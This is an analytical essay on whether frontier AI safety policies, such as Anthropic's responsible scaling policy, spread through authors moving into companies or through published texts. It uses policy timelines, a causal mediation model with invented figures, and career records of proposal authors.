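# Staff moves and the spread of safety proposals into AI company policies

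## Safety policies at AI companies and the question of how proposals reach them

A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules for testing its AI models for severe risks and for responding if a test shows danger. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write these policies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first one in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was renamed METR in late 2023.

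In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching that idea with METR in 2023. He says he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined the staff full-time in January 2025. By February 2026 he had "led the way" on a complete rewrite of the policy.

Anthropic had already had its policy for sixteen months when Karnofsky, one of the proposal's developers, took a job there, so the dates do not support the simple explanation that his hiring brought the proposal into the company. METR's advice may have led Anthropic to adopt it before then. Perhaps Anthropic's staff had read drafts and liked them, or the company wanted a policy of this kind anyway and later hired someone who agreed. Several other people who wrote safety proposals have joined AI companies, advised them or sat on their boards, and each case raises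 the same doubt about whether such proposals become company policy mainly because their authors move or because people read them. If the moves matter most, someone who writes a proposal and stays outside should expect it to have rather little effect.

### What a policy contains

The main element of an AI company's safety policy is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers required safeguards. A policy also needs evaluations to test whether a model is near the threshold, the safeguards themselves, and governance rules for who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the policy.

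METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer must ensure that users cannot get that help from the model, whether by training it to refuse, monitoring its use or restricting access. It must also ensure that nobody can steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, since a thief could run it without any of those restrictions. If the developer cannot prevent misuse by users, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and builds no further models with such abilities until its security improves. METR suggested an exception for a company that has tried everything else and believes its rivals' progress poses an unacceptable risk. That company could continue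 if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that this was no longer safe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each type of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, in which case OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

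Some of these policies lack the if-then core. METR compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had safeguards for deployment, some accountability arrangement and a plan for updates, but only nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a commitment to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. A company can therefore publish a frontier safety policy without adopting the main idea of METR's proposal, so any claim about how far the proposal spread has to specify which part of it.

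Applying a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic (2026) admitted when it announced its rewritten policy that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic had switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before establishing that a model had reached the threshold. When a rule leaves this much open, much of its effect depends on who interprets it, which is one reason to take staff moves seriously even if the policy texts are excellent.

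### Who drafts, approves and applies it

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or release models. Staff specialists draft the Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular public assessments of the dangers of its models, and the chief executive and the officer decide whether each one is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

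At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board supervises.

These rules specify who may propose and approve changes but barely address who drafts them. Karnofsky led Anthropic's rewrite as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, without holding either of the posts that can formally propose one. Outsiders would probably influence a policy at this drafting stage, whether through a job or a document, but companies publish little about drafting. Companies also revise their policies often. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so new colleagues and papers have had many chances to influence the text.

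### How the policies spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general proposal for RSPs |
| By November 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection publish statements on "responsible capability scaling" ahead of a British summit on AI safety |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
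| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish policies (four more join later) |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with published policies: the three early adopters (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and nine more, namely Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the rewrite of its RSP |

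ARC Evals published its post a week after Anthropic released its policy, so Anthropic cannot have got the idea from the published version. But ARC Evals had helped Anthropic write the policy, according to *Scaling AI Safely* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

It is harder to tell from the dates why the next companies adopted their policies. Anthropic credits its own example, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. But by December 2023 OpenAI's staff could also have read METR's post, and the British government had asked developers about this kind of policy before its summit. All of this happened in one autumn, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in being credited with influencing the other companies.

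Later policies are even weaker evidence, because governments now require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have similar requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with such rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. A company that publishes a policy because California requires one may never have been convinced by the proposal, whether it heard the idea from a colleague or read it in a paper. The voluntary policies from roughly the first two years are therefore the most relevant evidence.

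### Where the proposals come from

Many of the proposals come from evaluation nonprofits, grantmakers and governance institutes. Evaluation nonprofits such as METR produce tests of dangerous abilities and, increasingly, sample policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a policy for an imaginary developer, with suggested wording and blanks to fill in. METR has put it in the public domain so that any company can copy it. The draft is an attempt to influence companies through text alone, but METR's *Published company policies*, an online index of what developers have adopted, also includes an offer to support companies directly. Using both routes will make it hard to tell how much of METR's influence comes from each.

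Grantmakers fund research and the staff who write proposals. The most important one here is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Governance institutes analyse safety policies and recommend standards for them. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, adapted criteria for safety policies from ARC Evals' post and the Anthropic and OpenAI documents. It then judged both companies' policies against those criteria and sent the result to the US standards agency. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, analysed the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

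### Two claims and what to expect from each

One claim is that proposals reach companies mainly through people who have worked on them and then take a job at a company, advise it, help with the drafting or join the board (the personal channel). Its defenders can point to tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully write down and others learn by working with them. The rival claim is that proposals spread mainly as texts (the text channel). Company staff read a document and adopt what they find useful, and the author need never take part. Probably nobody holds either claim in a pure form, but they lead to different expectations.

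Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If proposals spread through people, a company's policy should change after an author joins or starts advising it, and companies should change their policies at different times as each gains its own contact. If they spread through documents, policy changes should follow publication, and companies that read the same document should make them at roughly the same time. Private drafts make the two harder to distinguish. Anthropic's first policy preceded the public proposal, which could reflect personal contact or a draft emailed to the company.

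If a proposal reaches a company through a published text, the company's policy should also show traces of that text, such as the same terms, the same order of parts, or a citation. An author who has joined the staff can rephrase the idea to fit how the company works, so the policy should resemble the proposal more in substance than in phrasing. But authors also reuse their own sentences, so shared wording alone is weak evidence of how a proposal arrived. The Federation of American Scientists judged OpenAI's first framework structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline, though with new terminology. Either a careful reader of the outline or a well-informed colleague might have produced that combination.

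Companies with no personal link to the authors should give the clearest test of whether reading a proposal is enough for a company to adopt it. If it is, their policies should be about as demanding as other companies' policies. Otherwise, they should adopt nothing, or take the format and leave out the hard parts. In METR's comparison, only the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lacked capability thresholds. That might reflect a lack of contact with the authors or, equally, the kinds of models these companies build, and METR's table cannot separate the two. Even a demanding policy from an unconnected company may owe more to the promise made in Seoul, or to the law, than to anyone there having read the proposals.

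A policy should weaken when its supporters leave if it depended on them rather than on its text. The change should appear first in how strictly the company applies the policy and only later in the text, which stays the same until the board approves a revision. But an author's presence doesn't guarantee strictness. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and the company dropped that commitment while Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, was on the staff.

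Two further possibilities complicate any count of cases. One is selection: a company may hire an author because it already agrees with the proposal, so the hire is a sign of the policy change rather than its cause. The other is mediation: a company's staff may read a proposal and hire its author, who then changes the policy. In that case both the text and the move contributed to the change, since the author would not have been offered the job without the text.

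No company has run an experiment on how safety proposals reach its policies, so the evidence is indirect. Career records show which authors moved, where and when. Enough dated documents survive to follow one proposal, the RSP, from its first outline to the 2026 rewrite. The policies contain citations and borrowed phrases, and the departures of safety staff give some indication of what happens to a policy after its supporters leave. Authors and company staff have described where they think they had influence, though they are not neutral. Outside AI, researchers have measured, in a few cases by experiment, how much ideas in science, business and government depend on the people who hold them.

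## Ways a hire, an adviser or a text can change a policy

Someone who works at an AI company can help draft its safety policy, revise it and apply it to each new model. A document can reach several companies at once, but it changes a company's policy only if people there choose to use it.

### What people bring

An author who joins a company brings tacit knowledge. Someone who has tested models for dangerous abilities will have a sense of how hard to push a model before concluding that it cannot do a task, and of which high scores mean little. They could put some of this in a paper, but probably not all of it. The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar limit to what papers could convey among scientists trying to build lasers. Without such judgement, a company may write a capability threshold that nobody can test.

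People also raise objections during drafting. An engineer may say that a safeguard would take a year to build, or a lawyer may say that a promise is too broad. A colleague can suggest a narrower promise the same day, while a paper addresses only the objections its author foresaw.

People at this stage can also remove an option before senior decision makers choose. In the 1920s British ministers designed a pension scheme that would save for its future costs. A committee of civil servants rejected it because they did not trust politicians to leave the fund alone, and in 1925 the government chose to pay pensions out of current income instead. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, infers from this sequence that the civil servants' beliefs mattered more than the ministers' wish to please voters, since the ministers had proposed the less popular option. The text of the final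 scheme does not show the committee's influence.

Staff may also trust a colleague sooner than a stranger. *Social Capital for Hire* (2012) points out that people who manage a firm's dealings with other firms can also bring those relationships to a new employer, and that the old employer may lose them. An evaluator who leaves METR for a developer might make it easier for that developer to ask METR for help, so a single hire could bring in advice from several people who still work there.

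Fewer people have formal authority over a policy. A board member can vote on it but may see only a finished draft. An adviser can rewrite the draft without the power to approve it, as Karnofsky did at Anthropic. An employee who runs the tests usually can't do either, but works with the policy every week and can notice when colleagues start to interpret a rule loosely.

Keeping the people behind a policy may matter as much as adopting it. Jacobs summarises the political scientist Margaret Weir's comparison of Keynesian economic policy in the United States and Britain. The United States introduced it earlier, but it lasted better in Britain. Weir attributes much of the difference to recruitment in the American bureaucracy, which had many political appointees and rapid turnover, so people with new ideas could get in easily but might not stay. A company that readily hires and loses outsiders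 might likewise change its policy early and then let it weaken.

### What a text can do without its author

A text can persuade readers who never meet the author. Monetarism, the view that governments should control inflation through the money supply, was well established among American economists before British think tanks and journalists took it up, and British policy changed only after that. But persuasion can be slow. According to the political scientist Peter Hall, whose study Jacobs also discusses, British policymakers kept using Keynesian methods through most of the 1970s despite poor results, and abandoned them after repeated failures that Keynesian theory could not explain. A good safety proposal might likewise have no effect for years, until a company has some reason to want an alternative to its current policy.

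Ready-made wording saves drafters work. A company that needs a policy by a certain date may take its definition of a threshold from METR's sample policy simply because one is already written there. That definition can affect what the company has to do later.

Rivals can use a text as a common reference. A developer considering a costly promise to pause will want to know whether its competitors are promising the same thing, which is easier to check if they all use the same terms. An author who joins one of the companies cannot easily give them all a common reference, and the move might even make the others suspicious of the proposal.

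A text can also get its author hired, since it shows an employer what the author knows and how they think.

Finally, publishing a policy gives a company's employees, journalists and regulators something to hold it to. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The company can still revise the text, or keep it and ignore it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan describe how an organisation's formal structure can diverge from the work its members do. So a published policy is only weak evidence that a proposal has changed anyone's conduct.

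Texts and people often change policies together. In *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues used the histories of 279 American organisations to explain why formal promotion procedures spread after 1964. Federal equal-opportunity law set broad goals, and personnel managers devised the procedures and spread them, so it makes little sense to credit the change to only the law or only the managers.

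### Expert networks and imitation

Political scientists have studied groups of specialists who carry ideas into government. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, writes that ideas "would be sterile without carriers" and calls such a group an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas expects them to have most influence when decision makers are uncertain, often after a shock, and to make that influence last by taking posts in the administration.

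METR's evaluators, the grantmakers on AI risk and the safety staff at AI companies look like an epistemic community. They share a concern about severe risks and are trying to get developers to adopt safeguards. It is less clear whether they agree enough on the evidence, given how little Anthropic can now conclude from its tests of biological knowledge. If the label fits, an author who moves from METR to a developer may be joining colleagues who have agreed with them for years, so the date of the move would be a poor guide to when the idea reached the developer.

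Haas also grants that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen. The experts may then only work out the details, or they may change the policy in ways its sponsors did not intend. An author could therefore have a large effect on how strict an AI company's policy is without affecting whether the company adopts it.

A text and an adviser both influenced Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s. In 1982 an international panel under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published a report on "common security", the idea that neither side in the Cold War could be safe unless the other felt safe too. The panel's Soviet member, Georgii Arbatov, headed a research institute in Moscow and became one of Mikhail Gorbachev's close foreign policy advisers. By February 1986 Gorbachev was describing security in very similar terms. The Reagan administration could have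 read the same report but was much less receptive, so the report's availability cannot explain why the two governments responded differently.

Arbatov's access to Gorbachev may have helped, because in the Soviet system a new idea had to reach the very top. But Gorbachev was also looking for a new foreign policy and had few firm views of his own, which made him unusually easy to convince. The text also contributed, because its publication in Moscow confronted Soviet readers with Western estimates of the balance of conventional forces in Europe.

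Cases like this show that experts can influence policy, but they are weak evidence of how often they do. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities looks at single cases and concentrates on scientists. Researchers are also more likely to write up an expert network that seems to have succeeded than one that nobody listened to.

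Organisations can also come to resemble each other without anyone being persuaded. *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published 1983) distinguishes three ways this happens. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from the need to look legitimate. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are uncertain what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with similar training and standards take jobs at different employers.

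All three probably affect AI companies, and they are hard to separate because they often occur together. Imitation also makes it hard to credit a proposal. A developer that copies Anthropic's policy is responding to a rival's text, and its staff may never have read the proposal behind it. If the proposal's author personally helped produce Anthropic's policy, the copy partly results from that help too, even though the author had no contact with the second company.

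### A causal model

A small model helps clarify what "mainly because of people" could mean. Let T = 1 if the author has published the proposal and T = 0 if not. H is whether a company hires the author, P is whether it adopts the policy, and C is whether it was already inclined to. The text can affect the policy directly (T → P) or by getting the author hired (T → H → P). The company's inclination affects both the hire and the policy (C → H and C → P).

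The computer scientist Pearl (2013) defines the quantities needed here in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. H(1) is the hiring decision the company would make if the text existed, and H(0) is the one it would make otherwise. P(t, h) is the policy outcome given hiring decision h and whether the text exists (t = 1) or not (t = 0). E is the average over companies.

- The total effect is E[P(1, H(1))] − E[P(0, H(0))]. It compares a world with the text to a world without it and lets hiring change as it will.
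- The direct effect is E[P(1, H(0))] − E[P(0, H(0))]. The text exists, but each company makes the hiring decision it would have made without it.
- The mediated effect is E[P(0, H(1))] − E[P(0, H(0))]. The text does not exist, but each company hires as if it did.

Consider an example, in which all the numbers are invented. A company's chance of adopting the policy is as follows:

| Invented chance of adoption | Author hired | Author not hired |
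|---|---|---|
| Text published | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| No text | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The "author" in the bottom row is the same person, who has the idea but has not published it. The text raises this person's chance of being hired by a company from 0.10 to 0.40. We assume for now that the company's prior inclination has no effect.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption with the text | 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.25 | 0.390 |
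| Adoption without it | 0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.10 | 0.135 |
| Total effect | 0.390 − 0.135 | 0.255 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.45) + 0.90 × (0.25 − 0.10) | 0.150 |
| Mediated effect | (0.40 − 0.10) × (0.45 − 0.10) | 0.105 |

Among 1,000 such companies, the text would lead 255 more to adopt the policy. About 150 would do so because of the text itself and 105 because the text led them to hire its author, so roughly 41% of the text's effect comes through hiring.

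The two parts add up to the total effect because the hire raises the chance of adoption by 0.35 whether or not the text exists. In practice, an author may be more effective with a published proposal to point to. Suppose the chance of adoption with both text and hire is 0.80 instead of 0.60. The total effect rises to 0.335, while the direct effect is 0.170 and the mediated effect is still 0.105. The remaining 0.060 arises only when the text and the hire occur together. Counting it as part of the direct effect puts the hire's share at 31%, while counting it as mediated puts the share at 49%. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that the split is not unique in such cases, so more data would not settle which percentage is right.

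### Companies that already agree

The company's prior inclination, C, may also affect whom it appoints. Jacobs describes the general problem that people who appoint others to act for them tend to choose those who share their goals.

Take 400 invented companies, all of which could have read the published text. Half were already inclined to adopt the policy.

| Invented companies | Hired the author | Of these, adopted | Did not hire | Of these, adopted |
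|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already inclined (200) | 140 | 91 (65%) | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| Not inclined (200) | 20 | 5 (25%) | 180 | 27 (15%) |
| All (400) | 160 | 96 (60%) | 240 | 60 (25%) |

Hiring the author raised adoption by 10 percentage points within each kind of company. The gap in the bottom row is 35 points, with 60% of the companies that hired the author adopting the policy, against 25% of the others. The other 25 points come from selection, because inclined companies make up seven-eighths of those that hired the author and only a quarter of those that did not. Someone who sees only the bottom row may attribute all 35 points to the hire.

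The bottom row would look the same even if hiring the author had no effect, as long as inclined companies adopted the policy 67% of the time and the rest adopted it 11% of the time.

The bottom row also matches the first example, where the text's total effect was 0.255 and 41% of it ran through the hire. If the hire adds 0.10 instead of 0.35, the mediated effect falls to 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. With the same total effect, the hire's share would be about 12%. Ignoring selection therefore attributes to the author's work in the job some of the effect that the text had without them.

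Selection can also bias the simple comparison in the other direction. A reluctant company might hire a well-known safety author to improve its reputation, and the comparison would then make the hire look less effective than it was. A company's inclinations also affect which texts it uses. Jacobs warns that decision makers can pick whichever existing ideas suit their interests and use them as "hooks" for a choice they made on other grounds. A citation in a policy, like a hire, may therefore reflect prior agreement. A company can even help bring about the text if its staff discuss the idea with the author before publication.

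Measuring C, the company's inclination, would solve much of this problem, but public records rarely show it. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) sets out the usual conditions for separating direct from mediated effects. One is that the analyst has accounted for whatever influences both the mediator (here the hire) and the outcome. An experiment that published proposals at random would give the total effect, but splitting that effect would still require knowing whom each company would have hired if the publication decision had gone the other way.

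Some evidence can still narrow the possibilities. A dated record of a company rejecting a proposal before its author arrived would count against selection. Comparisons within an organisation also help. Jacobs cites Andrew Bennett's finding that Soviet veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the strongest opponents within the military of the later war in Chechnya, although the military as a whole stood to gain from a larger role. The veterans belonged to the same institution as their colleagues, so their experience explains their opposition better than the institution's interests do. A similar study of an AI company would compare teams that worked with the proposal's author to teams that did not, but outsiders seldom have the access to do this.

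Proof of contact alone does not show that an idea changed a policy. Alastair Iain Johnston, another scholar whose work Jacobs reviews, found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before China became more constructive about arms control. But he concluded that the ideas they encountered there had not caused the change.

### Whether a text that works through its author has influence

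A sceptic could accept all this and still say that if a text affects a policy only by getting its author hired, the author changed the policy and the text had no independent influence.

The arithmetic contradicts the sceptic if "influence" means making a difference. Without the direct effect in the first example, the chance of adoption would be 0.45 with the hire and 0.10 without it, whether or not the text exists. The text would still raise the chance of a hire by 0.30, and therefore the chance of adoption by 0.105. In every 1,000 companies, 105 more would adopt the policy because somebody wrote the proposal, even though the text affects adoption only through the hire.

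When a company hires a proposal's author and later adopts the proposed policy, the proposal's content may not have affected the policy. The author might have got the same job by publishing an equally impressive paper on another subject, and then argued for the same policy. In that case the proposal served only as proof of ability, and the policy came from the author's views and skill. But if the company hired the author because of this particular proposal, its content did affect the policy, even if the author later had to do all the persuading. Job advertisements, interview notes or the recollections of whoever made the hire might show which happened.

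Sometimes it is impossible to say whether the person or the text changed the policy. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose a company likewise hires the author only if the text exists, and adopts the policy only if it has both. The text then determines whether the company adopts the policy. Yet its direct effect is zero, because the text doesn't lead to adoption without the hire, and its mediated effect, through the hire, is also zero, because hiring the author without the text wouldn't lead to adoption either.

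Credit for a policy change therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for people and texts, but someone deciding whether to take a job still needs to know what effect their writing would have if they stayed outside. They can find this by comparing companies with and without the text when nobody hires the author, which in the first example gives 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. For the company that needs both the text and the hire, the difference is zero, so the proposal would have an effect there only if the author took the job.

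## Career records of proposal authors who joined or advised AI companies

Job announcements, board notices and papers' author lists are dated, so they can show whether a company adopted a proposal before or after its author arrived. Everyone in this table wrote or developed a specific proposal and held a formal role at a frontier developer.

| Author | Proposal | Role at a company | What the company did | Order of events |
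|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Responsible scaling, with METR (2023) | Anthropic: adviser from about autumn 2024, staff from January 2025 | Adopted an RSP in September 2023; Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite | Policy, text, move |
| Paul Christiano | Responsible scaling, through the Alignment Research Center (2023) | Trustee at Anthropic, September 2023 to April 2024 | Adopted an RSP in September 2023 | Policy and appointment in the same month |
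| Paul Christiano | Stronger safeguards and shared standards (September 2026) | OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 | Too early to tell | Text and move together |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Windfall clause (2020) | OpenAI, by the time the report came out | No known adoption | Text and move together, no policy |
| Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe | Windfall clause (2020) | Leung later at OpenAI, Dafoe at DeepMind from 2021 | No known adoption | Text, move, no policy |
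| Toby Shevlane, Allan Dafoe | Testing models for extreme risks (May 2023) | Both already at Google DeepMind | Published a safety framework built on such tests in May 2024 | Move, text, policy |
| Dan Hendrycks | Tests of hazardous knowledge and honesty (2024 and 2025) | Adviser to xAI from July 2023 | Used the tests in its 2025 framework | Move, text, policy |
| Kyle Fish | Preparing for possible AI welfare (late 2024) | Anthropic, from about September 2024 | Started a research programme in April 2025 | Move, text, programme |

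The evidence that a hire led to a policy is strongest when the author publishes first, then joins the company, and the company adopts the idea afterwards. No case here fits that order cleanly. Leung and Dafoe published and then moved, but neither of their new employers is known to have signed a windfall clause. In the cases where a company adopted an idea after it was published, the authors already worked for the company or advised it when they published. They may still have had a large influence on the policy, but the company can't have brought them in because of the published text.

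### Evaluators and the Anthropic trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose some of its directors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* predicted that the trustees would stay out of ordinary business and focus on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risk, even if a rival might then reach the market first.

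Christiano was one of the first five trustees. From 2017 to 2021 he had led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. Anthropic's board chose the trustees after a year-long search and announced them in the same month it adopted its RSP. The board therefore already wanted such a policy when it picked the founder of the organisation that had helped to write it, so selection explains his appointment better than persuasion does.

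Christiano also had little time to use his position as a trustee. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that Anthropic had published too little to show that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. According to updates to the post, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stein-Perlman worried that the trust had lost both of its AI safety experts without replacing them.

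Christiano served as a trustee for about seven months and left before the trust had visibly used its main power, choosing directors. The next month it made its first publicly announced choice, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of a data infrastructure company. Christiano may have given useful advice in private, and the trustees have something to advise on because Anthropic has promised them quarterly reports on how it is carrying out the RSP. But his dates of service don't show whether anyone took his advice.

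The trust now has more formal power. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust had appointed four of the seven directors and could also block some company decisions. By then, Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five trustees left. His fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar when Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

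The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing for its share sale and concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. By his reading, the founders and employees can together overrule it. The trust gained most of its power after Christiano, the best-known author of safety proposals, had left. This timing complicates the use of his seat as evidence for the personal channel.

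Staff have moved in both directions between evaluation nonprofits and AI companies. Christiano and Beth Barnes left OpenAI for the nonprofit world, where Barnes founded the team that became METR. Karnofsky moved from the nonprofit world to a company after developing the RSP idea with METR. Some nonprofit staff had first learned evaluation work at a company, which complicates the idea that outsiders brought this expertise into the companies.

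Christiano's second appointment may be a better test. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also kept a post as a technical adviser in the US government and promised to recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

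In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote that he wants developers to improve their safeguards, slowing development if necessary, share evidence about risks and how well the safeguards work, and work towards common safety standards. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Later researchers can compare his statement with future versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to see whether the company moved towards his positions after he joined. Because he joined and published the statement at the same time, this comparison can't separate his influence as a board member from the influence of the statement itself.

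### Grantmakers on company boards

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI and obtained a seat on its board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, took the seat and shared responsibility for overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, intensive analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

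New directors rarely publish such a plan in advance. Open Philanthropy intended to check later whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, and the obvious candidate for such a difference is OpenAI's Charter. In early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its four directors and promised to set out its principles in the coming months. It published the Charter that April, committing to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A director concerned with governance might well have pressed for such a commitment, but others at OpenAI might equally have wanted it, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

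OpenAI's first frontier safety policy is a poorer candidate. It appeared in December 2023, more than two years after Karnofsky had left the board.

In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter who had reviewed the correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky about it concluded that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. That seems right, and it applies to every board seat discussed here, because minutes don't show whether a director persuaded colleagues in conversation or merely agreed with them.

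There is also good reason to suspect selection. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy first, about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it and no longer knew of any clear disagreement with them. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's researchers were therefore advising Open Philanthropy before it had a director at OpenAI, and ideas about safety probably travelled in both directions.

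Those relationships carried over to Anthropic, which the Amodeis founded with others in 2021. When Anthropic adopted its RSP in September 2023, its four directors included Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky's later job at Anthropic centres on designing the RSP. Classifying him as an outsider until he started that job would be a serious mistake.

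Anthropic's notice *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* also reported that Muehlhauser had stepped down from the board in 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic presented his departure and the appointment of Kreps, a businessman, as separate changes. Stein-Perlman accepted that but wished that someone focused on safety had taken the vacant seat.

OpenAI's link to Open Philanthropy also outlasted Karnofsky's term. In September 2021, OpenAI appointed Helen Toner to its board (OpenAI, 2021). She was a policy researcher at Georgetown University and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Neither Toner nor Muehlhauser joined a board as the author of a particular proposal, so neither case offers a single idea whose adoption could be checked. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, took a staff job at Anthropic in 2025.

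As soon as Anthropic named its first trustees, critics objected that people from the Open Philanthropy network had taken all the powerful roles. Some trustees did have ties to the network, though these varied in strength. Shah had worked at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. In 2025, after Matheny had left the trust, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at his discretion.

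In the closest thing to a reply, Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits, and had made sure they had no financial stake in the company. That addresses the concern about money, but not the concern that five people who already move in the same circles may share the same blind spots. Later appointments have widened the membership, but the circle is still small. Cuéllar, one of the later appointees, was president of the Carnegie Endowment when it took on Karnofsky as a visiting scholar in 2024.

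### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is the best-documented case of researchers moving to AI companies that did not adopt their proposal. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and four colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, now GovAI, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. They worried that AI might put many people out of work while most of the gains went to the shareholders of a few firms.

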